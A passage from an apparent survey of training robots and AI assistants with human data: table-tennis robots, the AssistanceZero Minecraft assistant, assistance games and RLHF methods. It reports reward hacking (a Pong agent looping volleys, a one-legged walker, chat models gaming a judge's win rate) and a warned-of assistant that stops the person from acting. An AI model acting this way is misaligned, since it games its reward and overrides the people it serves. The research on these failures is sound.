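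### How people's shots change

The fitted ranges give a direct record of how people's play shifted. These are the figures for one of the five players:

| Metres per second | Before playing with the robot | After one session | After two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest shot towards the robot | 6.4 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fastest sideways movement | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Lowest vertical speed | 0.9 up | 1.1 down | 1.3 down |

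At first, every ball left this player's paddle moving upwards. Once the robot started returning balls, the player also hit down on them, and harder. This change is partly because the first recording consisted of gentle lobs hit on request. Even so, a robot trained only on that recording would have had no practice with a large share of the balls it later faced.

Across the players, the second refit changed the ranges less than the first, and the researchers took this as a sign that three rounds were enough. This is fairly weak evidence, because each refit used all the shots recorded so far, and the extremes of a growing collection tend to move more slowly even if the person keeps changing. The intermediate players' shots were still shifting after the second session, and their robots were still improving in the third round. The beginners' shots and their robots' performance had largely settled.

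The ranges also leave out how people react to the robot. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) calls a human model *open-loop* if its actions do not depend on what the robot does, and *interactive* if they do. An open-loop model cannot predict how people will respond to a new kind of return, so the only way to find out is to run another session with them. The same applies to user simulators when the chat assistant has changed since they were built.

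People also get better with practice, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the robot. In *SymBridge* (2025), a study of robots that respond to people's movements, users' ratings rose over repeated interactions even when the model controlling the robot stayed the same. Abeyruwan and colleagues tried to limit this effect by holding the blind tests at the end, when the players had probably done most of their learning.

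### Google DeepMind's competitive robot

An opponent who wants to win looks for shots the robot cannot return, so competitive play needs a wider range of skills. Fine-tuning each skill for six hours with one person would have been impractical. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, therefore stopped training on the real robot. People still played against it, but only to supply new ball data for the simulator and to test the results. This made the simulator's accuracy more important, and the team put considerable effort into modelling spin and the paddle's rubber.

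They also based the simulated shots on real ones. Forty minutes of play between people, plus 480 balls from a throwing machine, gave about 2,600 *ball states*, each consisting of a ball's position, velocity and spin at the start of its flight. The simulator replayed these states with small random changes instead of drawing each quantity separately from a range. Separate draws can combine a very fast forward speed with a steep upward one, which people seldom do. Replaying whole states keeps realistic combinations together and avoids training on impossible shots.

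The team then spent three months alternating between training the robot in simulation and having it play against people, with more than 50 opponents in all. Seven cycles brought the collection to 14,200 rally balls, and two cycles raised a separate set of serves from 900 to 3,400. Adding mirror images doubled the rally set. During training, the simulator drew more often from the types of ball that the robot returned badly. The robot's performance was still improving after the seventh cycle.

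The mix of balls varied widely between cycles. Fast balls made up 18% of the initial set but only about 2% of the balls collected in the second to fifth cycles. The third cycle contained no lobs, while 551 of the 898 lobs in the final set came from the sixth. Differences in opponents and session aims probably explain some of this variation. No single round of collection would have covered the range of balls people hit. Even the final set had too few fast balls to train a specialist skill for them, although the hardware's speed was also a limit.

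### Seventeen skills and a layer that chooses

The robot's policy has two levels. The lower level has 17 small networks, each trained for one skill, such as a fast backhand or a forehand aimed to the left. Thirteen are for rallies and four are for returning serves. The forehand and backhand networks used as starting points for most of the others each trained for about 2.4 billion simulated steps.

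The upper level picks one skill each time the opponent hits the ball. In a rally, it works like this:

1. A network chooses forehand or backhand.
2. The controller looks up how each skill has performed on similar balls. These records come from simulation, corrected with 91 to 257 real balls per skill from sessions with four researchers.
3. Five handwritten rules each nominate a skill. One rule favours fast returns, for example, and another aims at the opponent's weaker side.
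4. The controller picks a nominee at random, with a probability proportional to exp(H + R).

R is the expected return rate from the records, and H is a preference that the controller adjusts after every shot according to whether the ball landed on the table. Suppose two nominees have return rates of 0.8 and 0.7 and equal preferences. The controller then picks the first one 52% of the time. If the first nominee's shots keep missing against this opponent and its preference falls by 1, that drops to 29%. The controller starts with the same preferences for every opponent and carries the updated values over from game to game.

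This method needs little human data during a match because the controller has only a handful of numbers to learn. But the controller can only choose among skills the robot already has.

### Results against 29 players

In the final test, the robot played matches against 29 people who had not played it before. A professional coach had graded their skill in advance.

| Opponents | Matches won by the robot | Points won by the robot |
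|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and above | 0% | 34% |
| All | 45% | 49% |

The matches used rules modified to suit the robot. It could not serve, so the person always did, and neither side could win a point on the serve. In a smaller test, five people could score on their own serves, and the robot won one match.

Opponents changed their play within a single match. The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, many of whom were still getting used to it. By the second game, skilled players had found its weaknesses, especially against underspin. Those who mentioned underspin in their comments on the later games were significantly more likely to have won. The robot returned about half of the balls with some underspin and almost none with heavy underspin.

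Only 9% of the rally balls in the training set had underspin, but more recordings alone would not have fixed the robot's trouble with these balls. Underspin keeps the ball low, and a safety rule stopped the paddle from getting close to the table. The robot also struggled to detect extreme spin.

In simulation, the rally skills landed between 58% and 73% of balls on the opponent's side, compared with about 43% across all rally shots in the matches. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the sim-to-real gap and partly to people hitting more difficult balls when they are trying to win. The robot did somewhat better against intermediate players in the third game, which the researchers credit to its adaptation. Its preferences among the forehand skills often shifted by half or more during a match, while its preferences among the backhand skills barely changed.

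### Ace and professional opponents

Sony AI's Ace, a custom-built arm with eight joints, has since reached professional level. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. Between February and April 2026 it played eight professionals and beat seven of them at least once, including Miu Hirano, formerly ranked fifth in the world, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ace beat eight of nine opponents, apparently because one player came on two days and was counted twice. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires.

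Ace's rally policy trains entirely in simulation, without fine-tuning on the real robot, but the simulated balls depend on matches with people. After the 2025 matches, Sony AI added the opponents' shots to the training set, along with shots from internal matches against professionals. Sony AI calls the problem iterative because Ace has to play stronger and stronger people to collect data on how they play. The 2026 professionals hit the ball about as fast as the 2025 opponents but with much more spin, so the earlier recordings would have prepared Ace poorly for them.

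The matches also exposed errors in the simulated physics. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that the team didn't discover that its model overestimated air resistance on very fast balls until the robot faced harder smashes. As the robot improved, its opponents hit faster shots with more spin, which the team used to correct the simulator and improve the robot further.

It is hard to say how much of Ace's improvement came from the human data. Sony AI also enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors and sped up the ball tracking, and its account does not include the number of shots it recorded.

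### Humanoid players

Conventions matter less in competitive table tennis than in Overcooked or Hanabi, but self-play is still limited because a simulated copy of a robot hits only the shots that the robot can hit.

In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to play table tennis without any live sessions. In simulation, it first learned to return balls from a programmed launcher to chosen spots on the table, then rallied with an earlier version of itself. This self-play improved its accuracy and return rate in rallies more than the same amount of extra practice with the launcher did. Finally, they kept its strokes unchanged and used self-play to teach it where to aim. In simulation, it won 73% of points against a version that always aimed away from the opponent. The real robot played complete 11-point games against one recreational player. Games against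 a single amateur are little evidence of how it would cope with a skilled player looking for its weaknesses.

Other humanoids have mostly shown that they can rally with a cooperative partner. *HITTER* (2025) reports a 106-shot rally with a person and 24 returns from 26 thrown balls. The tennis robot in *ATHLETE* (2026) hit 53 of 60 balls and rallied with people of varying experience.

Several teams use another kind of human data, recordings of how people move. *Humanoid Badminton* (2026) starts from a small, imperfect set of recorded strokes and generates many variations of each in simulation. Its robot can sustain rallies with people that include jumping returns. The University of Hong Kong's team recorded over 100 hours of coaches and professional players, according to Beijing News' *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026). The team's leader thought this made the robot's strokes more varied and human-like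 than those of teams with less data. But the team lost the final of the August 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games 2–0 to a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (Zhang, *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, 2026). At the opening ceremony, a humanoid exchanged 20 shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning, who was feeding it balls to keep the rally going.

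### Helping and touching people

Outside sport, researchers have used simulation in a similar way to train robots that work close to people. *GenPHRI* (2026) used 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 100 different virtual bodies to train policies for bathing people and scratching an itch. The researchers then tried the policies, without further training, on 12 participants.

*HRIBench* (2026) measured what simulation adds to a small amount of human data. Its tasks included following a person's gestures and fetching objects in a shared workspace. For each task, people recorded 20 demonstrations by steering a robot arm remotely. A policy adapted with these recordings alone succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. A policy that practised on simulated interactions before learning from the same recordings succeeded in 13 of 30.

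## Minecraft: a building assistant that learns the goal while it helps

In Hanabi, driving and table tennis, the designers know what counts as success and can write it into the reward, but an assistant often has to help with a task whose goal only its user knows. Recording demonstrations of every goal a user might have would take an impossible amount of human time. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without showing the assistant the plan. It used only 18 recorded games to model how people build.

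### Assistance games

The approach rests on a definition from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In what researchers now call an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and both receive the reward

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the current state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant (or robot), and θ describes the goal. Only the person knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it watches.

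The assistant gets the same reward as the person, so it does better if it works out the goal, and the person does better by making the goal clear. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't teach a watching robot much. Pointing out the spare supplies as well takes extra time but leads to better help later.

Assistance games can require less human data because a simulator can supply the goals. It draws a goal at random, a model of a human pursues it, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the goal. The simulator has the true goal, so it can correct the assistant's guesses without human labels. People only have to show how they build, and a few houses may be enough.

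Laidlaw and colleagues' version takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A correct action, such as placing a block where it belongs or breaking one that doesn't, earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1 point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The houses are also human data, from a collection called CraftAssist, whose creators asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the houses to fit and kept a separate set for testing.

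### Inferring the house from a few blocks

Suppose there are only two candidate houses. House A is all stone. House B has the same stone floor, but its walls are wooden and stand one block further in. The assistant considers them equally likely. According to its human model, a person building A places a stone block next with probability 0.9, and a person building B does so with probability 0.3. The person places a stone block, and Bayes' rule gives

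P(A | stone) = (0.9 · 0.5) / (0.9 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.5) = 0.75

A second stone block raises the probability to 0.9. Before the first block, adding a piece of A's outer wall had an expected reward of zero, because it was equally likely to gain or lose a point. After one block the expected reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and after two it is 0.8. If the assistant waits for more blocks, it is less likely to make a mistake but has less of the house left to help with. *MindZero* (2026) also describes this trade-off for assistants that infer goals during a task.

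No program could apply Bayes' rule to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses one by one. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each location, given everything that has happened so far. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct type. On average, this penalty is lowest when the network's predictions match the rule's, so the network learns to approximate the rule from examples.

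### Planning with an unknown goal

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither, because the result depends on what the person does next and the reward depends on the hidden house. The network therefore has four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, the total future reward, the person's next action, and the house. Each simulated sequence goes as follows:

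1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that the network recommends, that scored well in earlier tries, or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It works out how the building would change and estimates the reward by averaging over the network's predictions of the house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not tried before. There the network estimates the remaining reward, and the search uses the total to update its scores for the actions that led there.

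During training, the assistant runs 100 of these simulations before each action and favours the action that the search tried most often. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the human model's actions and the true house. It also penalises sudden changes in the house predictions, because the network tended to predict recently seen houses too often. Training took about 8.2 million steps, equivalent to about 5,500 full-length games.

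### Human models from 18 games

Five people played the 18 games, probably for a few hours in total. They saw the house as a transparent blueprint. They built alone in half of the games. In the other half, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models. Two used no recordings and learned to build as fast as possible, one with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones, one trained on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on both. The other three each added piKL, the anchored search from Diplomacy, to one of the clones. The table compares the two models without recordings, the clone trained on all 18 games, its piKL version, and real people. A lower prediction error is better, and an error of 1.9 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of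 about 15%.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.2 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.9 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 2.0 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone predicted single actions best but built more slowly than people, apparently because its errors compounded. Adding the search brought its pace close to theirs and reduced its accuracy only slightly. The search needed some tuning because it built too slowly when it followed the clone more closely and too fast when it followed the clone less closely.

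Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. For the study with people, the researchers chose the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table.

### Comparison with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning

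The table gives results on unseen houses. The first three rows use the clone as the builder and the last four use piKL, so only rows with the same builder are comparable.

| Builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Clone | best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Clone | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
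| piKL | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO has to learn both what the house is and how to help build it from a single noisy score. Early in training, most blocks it places are wrong and lose points, so it learns to build almost nothing. The version in the table got an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block and was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might get more reward by stopping the person from acting and doing the work itself.

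The assistant that predicts the builder learned from 10,000 games played by the clone. Like code autocomplete, it acts when it is confident about what the builder will do next. The imitating assistant started from that network and then trained on the experienced player's actions in the nine assisted games. Nine games are very little data for imitation, so its poor result doesn't show that imitation would fail with more. AssistanceZero made much better use of the same recording sessions. The study didn't include an assistant trained on human judgments, because a single step to the left or right is hard to grade on its own.

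### The study with 16 people

Sixteen people then each built one unseen house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human player, in varied order to balance out the effects of practice. They did not know which assistant they had.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitating assistant's at 1.7. The 90% margins were between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so AssistanceZero's lead over the imitating assistant is clear. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone, though the test was one-sided at the 5% level and the group was small.

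The assistant can give some help without knowing much about the house. In Laidlaw and colleagues' videos, it digs out a foundation after the player outlines it, and continues a roof the player has started. The assistant also learns from corrections. In one game it built the walls one block too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it helped break the rest.

### When the human model is wrong

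Everything the assistant infers depends on its human model. In the example with two houses, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 would make sense if people placed blocks in any order. But if people always start with the floor, which is stone in both houses, a stone block has a probability of 0.9 either way. It is no evidence about the walls, so the assistant should stay at 50%. With the wrong model, the assistant reaches 96% after three blocks and starts putting up stone walls, even if the person wants wooden ones. More floor blocks make the error worse, because the assistant counts each one as new evidence.

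The person may not even be able to correct the mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot and a person taking turns to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. An L needs one more on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other shape needs two at the side. The robot gives the other shape a prior probability of b and assumes that the person builds as if alone, so someone who wants an L is equally likely to start with either block. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's probability for the other shape becomes

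b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot adds a block on top and completes an L. If the person starts on top, the robot completes an L by adding a block at the side, so a person who wants the other shape cannot get it either way.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose their actions with its reaction in mind. Someone who wants an L would then start on top to avoid confusion, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. They prove that this works in one step when every goal has its own signalling action and signalling has no downside. They tested the remedy only by calculation, and it relies on another assumption about people. If people who want an L actually start at the side half the time, the new robot will misread them in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of games, compared with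 20% for the old robot.

AssistanceZero is also vulnerable to this problem because its piKL human model plans as though the assistant will do nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with real users. They responded by testing each assistant with human models it had not trained with, and then with people. The first test has the same weakness as the human proxies in Overcooked, since six of the eight models learned from the same 18 games. The study with people is better evidence that the human model was good enough for this task, where every participant had a fixed blueprint to follow.

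How accurate a human model has to be is partly a mathematical question. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their worst case requires people to deviate at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition, they also proved that

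average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · average D(person‖model)

where c is a constant that depends on how sharply behaviour changes with the goal. Halving the divergence between the model and real behaviour therefore halves the bound. They checked this with a clone of ten people playing a moon-landing game, and the inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model approached the clone.

The kind of error also matters. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. Across the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot with a wrong model is sometimes better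 off deferring to the person.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) does not fix the human model in advance. It gives learning methods for both the person and the assistant to use over repeated games. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned, and guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable. But the person has to follow a prescribed learning method, which real users may not do.

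### Helping without inferring a goal

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people may also change their minds or not know what they want. An assistant can instead maximise the person's *empowerment*, meaning how much their own actions can influence what happens next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a coding assistant, using only programs that people had already written. A language model estimates how predictable the text of each program is, and the assistant is trained to complete the text only as far as it stays predictable. For example, suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the combined probability has to stay above 0.5. The assistant writes the first three, which have a combined probability of 0.65, and leaves the fourth to the programmer because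 it would lower the total to 0.19.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The method doesn't need a model of what the programmer wants, but it accounts only for the programmer's influence, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one person can reduce the influence of others nearby.

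## Learning from comparisons: from simulated robots to chat models

The Minecraft assistant infers a goal by watching a person work towards it, so the person must be able to do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with the joints of a one-legged robot, and it is hard to write a reward that describes a good one. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on such judgments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

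People could not judge everything an agent does in training, which can amount to thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues instead used people's choices to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate new behaviour, and the agent trained against its predictions. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acts in simulation and learns to maximise the predicted reward.
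2. A program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or skips the pair if it is impossible to compare.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far, and the agent continues with the updated predictions.

People saw less than 1% of the agent's experience. The researchers also chose the clip length to save people's time. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took rose in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips in that range.

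### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model gives a number to every step, whereas people only say which clip they prefer. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects the two:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. The chance that a clip is preferred depends only on the difference between these totals. If they are equal, each clip has a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives the clip with the higher total a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess convert into winning chances in much the same way.

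Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model scores clip 1 one point higher than clip 2. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by more.

People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is picked at random. This caps every predicted probability at 95%. Suppose someone presses the wrong button for two clips whose rewards differ by 10. The formula without the cap gives that choice a probability of 0.00005 and a loss of 10, so training would distort the reward model to fit the mistake. With the cap, the loss is 3 and barely changes with the predicted rewards, so the mistake has almost no effect on training.

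### The backflip

The simulated robot, a single jointed leg called Hopper, learned to flip, land upright and flip again after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching the robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a short account of the work, describes this as "900 bits of feedback", the most information that 900 choices between two clips can carry.

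For standard tasks with a known score, contractors supplied most of the comparisons. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per pair of clips. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On a four-legged robot, human choices worked better than choices generated from the true score, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

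Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, where short clips are confusing, the agent never got past the first level.

### PEBBLE: exploring before asking

An untrained agent moves almost at random, so the first questions show people pairs of clips in which nothing much happens. These are hard to judge and teach the reward model little. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, addressed this by letting the agent explore before anyone judged it. During this phase the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

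reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

The neighbours are states the agent has already visited, so a large distance to them means the current state is new. Exploration takes no human time, and afterwards the agent can show people a variety of movements.

PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. Christiano and colleagues used training algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour, partly because the rewards attached to older steps go out of date when the reward model changes. The record of what happened remains valid, so PEBBLE recalculates the reward for every stored step whenever the reward model changes, and the agent can keep learning from all of them.

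Lee and colleagues ran most of their tests with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 of these choices matched an agent trained directly on the true score. Their version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 choices, did worse than its own counterpart trained on the true score. On the four-legged walking task, relabelling and exploration each improved the results.

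The researchers again acted as the human trainers and taught a Hopper robot to backflip with 50 comparisons. The drop from 900 is impressive, but it is not a controlled result, because the training algorithms differed and neither team measured the quality of the flips.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so it can favour behaviour that the model overrates. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. In Overcooked, agents trained with a human clone similarly exploited the clone's errors.

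When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Asking for comparisons throughout training helps prevent this, because people see new tricks as they appear and can rate them lower.

Rewards written by hand have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues found that a two-legged robot could get the maximum score on a standard walking task while using only one leg. They used 200 human comparisons to teach it to walk on both legs.

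Developers of chat models adopted the approach under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To limit over-optimisation, training usually charges the chat model for departing from an earlier version of itself, π_ref, and maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ·D(π‖π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's prediction. This is the piKL formula from Diplomacy with the earlier chat model in place of the human clone. The best policy therefore has the same form, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r/λ). Solving for the reward gives

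r = λ·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two answers' rewards. The remaining expression involves only the chat model and its earlier version, so *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) can train the chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The built-in penalty does not always prevent over-optimisation. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models by DPO, with other AI models as judges. They measured each model's *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred its answer to the earlier version's. With the weakest judge, some models won more than 90% of the time while their average accuracy on seven standard tests fell by more than 10 points. The same judge had supplied the training labels, so the win rate did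 not reveal the drop in accuracy.

### What a comparison can teach

Choosing comparisons carefully takes extra computation, which was hardly worthwhile in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run with 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computation. Careful selection is more worthwhile when experts make the comparisons, because their time is more expensive. If a lawyer earning $400 an hour took three minutes over each comparison, 200,000 comparisons would cost $4 million.

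The information in an answer depends on how predictable it is. If people choose the first option with probability p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to 1 bit for a 50–50 comparison, 0.47 bits at 90–10 and 0.08 bits at 99–1. It seems to follow that a program should ask about the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, and PEBBLE's usual rule did so.

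But an answer can be unpredictable for two reasons. The reward model may not yet know which option people prefer, and a label can help with that. Or people may disagree among themselves, in which case another label says little about the next person's choice. To separate the two, researchers train several reward models on the same comparisons and look at how far their predictions differ. This table assumes that half of the models make one prediction and half the other:

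| Pair | First half predict | Second half predict | Bits in the answer | Bits about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.53 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |

The last column is H of the average prediction minus the average of H over the models. For pair A, every model predicts an even split, so a label cannot distinguish between them. For pair B, a single label is strong evidence for half of the models and against the other half. Selecting pairs by unpredictability alone would rank A and B equally, while selecting them by disagreement between the models would favor B.

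Most of the information in a human label can be noise. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a simulator of human choices from real comparisons of chat answers. When they gave it the same pair twice, it made the same choice only 62% of the time on average, which they attribute mainly to differences between the people in the data. A pair with exactly that rate splits people about 74–26. Even if the reward model rated both answers equally likely to be the majority's preference, one label on that pair would supply at most 0.18 bits about which answer the majority preferred, so it would take at least five or six labels to gather one bit.

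Choosing comparisons by how much reward models disagree has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues used three reward models and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that choosing by either disagreement or unpredictability beat random choice on a difficult walking task but not on easier ones.

In the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, the disagreement rule worked very well early on but then fell far behind *double Thompson sampling*. This rule picks two reward models at random and pairs the answer that each one scores highest. It therefore concentrates on answers that might be the best, whereas the disagreement rule can use labels to find out exactly how bad a poor answer is. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the level that random choice reached with 30,000.

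### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The 2024 experiments trained only the reward model and left the chat model unchanged. The final system wrote 100 answers and returned the one with the highest predicted reward. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained the reward model and the chat model together, using a version of Gemma with nine billion parameters as the chat model.

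Their point of comparison is *offline* training, which collects all the comparisons on answers from the original chat model, fits the reward model, and only then trains the chat model. By the end, the chat model may be writing answers quite unlike the ones in the comparisons. The new method works through the prompts in batches of 64 and updates both models after each batch:

1. The chat model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
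2. A program selects two of the 16 and asks for a choice between them.
3. The reward model trains on the 64 new choices.
4. The chat model trains on the reward model's predictions for the two selected answers, and for the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.
5. The chat model writes 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts and trains on the reward model's predictions for those, without any new choices.

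The fifth step gets more use out of each label, because the reward model can rate any number of answers that nobody has judged.

**The positive term.** When the chat model trains on an answer Y paired with another answer, its weights change in the direction

(p − ½ + ε)·∇ln π(Y) − β·∇D(π̄‖π)

Here p is the predicted probability that Y wins, and ∇ln π(Y) is the direction that makes Y more likely. The second part is a KL penalty, weighted by β, that pulls the model towards π̄, a running average of its own recent versions. Unlike an anchor policy, π̄ changes during training.

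The team saw earlier methods of this kind improve for a while and then rapidly get worse. The small positive number ε prevents this collapse. If p = 0.8, the better answer gets a weight of +0.3 without ε, and the worse one gets −0.3. Setting ε to 0.05 would change the weights to +0.35 and −0.25, so training would encourage the better answer more than it discouraged the worse one. The team also tried training more slowly and going back to a version saved before the collapse, but both gave worse results than adding ε.

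Asghari and colleagues do not explain why the term works. One plausible reason is that making an answer less likely does not control which text becomes more likely instead, and that text can be worse than any of the 16 answers.

Training 100 full reward models would take a lot of compute, so the team attached 100 small networks, called *heads*, to a single reward model. The heads share the large network's processing of the prompt and answer, and together they add less than 5% to its size. Each head makes its own adjustment to the main reward prediction, with part coming from a fixed random network and part from a network trained on the comparisons. With enough labels for a certain kind of answer, the trained parts learn to compensate for the random parts, and the heads' predictions converge. For unfamiliar answers, the predictions stay spread out.

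Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. For each pair, the program calculates every head's probability that the first answer wins, and it selects the pair for which these probabilities vary most. For one prompt, which asked whether a remark about getting water from food was positive or negative, that pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The probabilities varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those two would reveal almost nothing about which verdict people prefer.

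This is essentially the rule that underperformed in 2024. It may work better here because the chat model improves during training, so fewer labels are wasted on poor answers.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method reached the same win rate over the original chat model as offline training did with 200,000.

### Choices made by a model

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the Gemma model, made all the choices in this experiment, and no people took part. Its developers had trained it on real human feedback, but Asghari and colleagues do not say how much. For each pair of answers, it calculated two rewards, converted them into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and picked an answer at random according to that probability. It only chose between finished answers, unlike the simulated users that hold whole conversations with a writing assistant.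 The same model then calculated the win rates on 1,000 new prompts.

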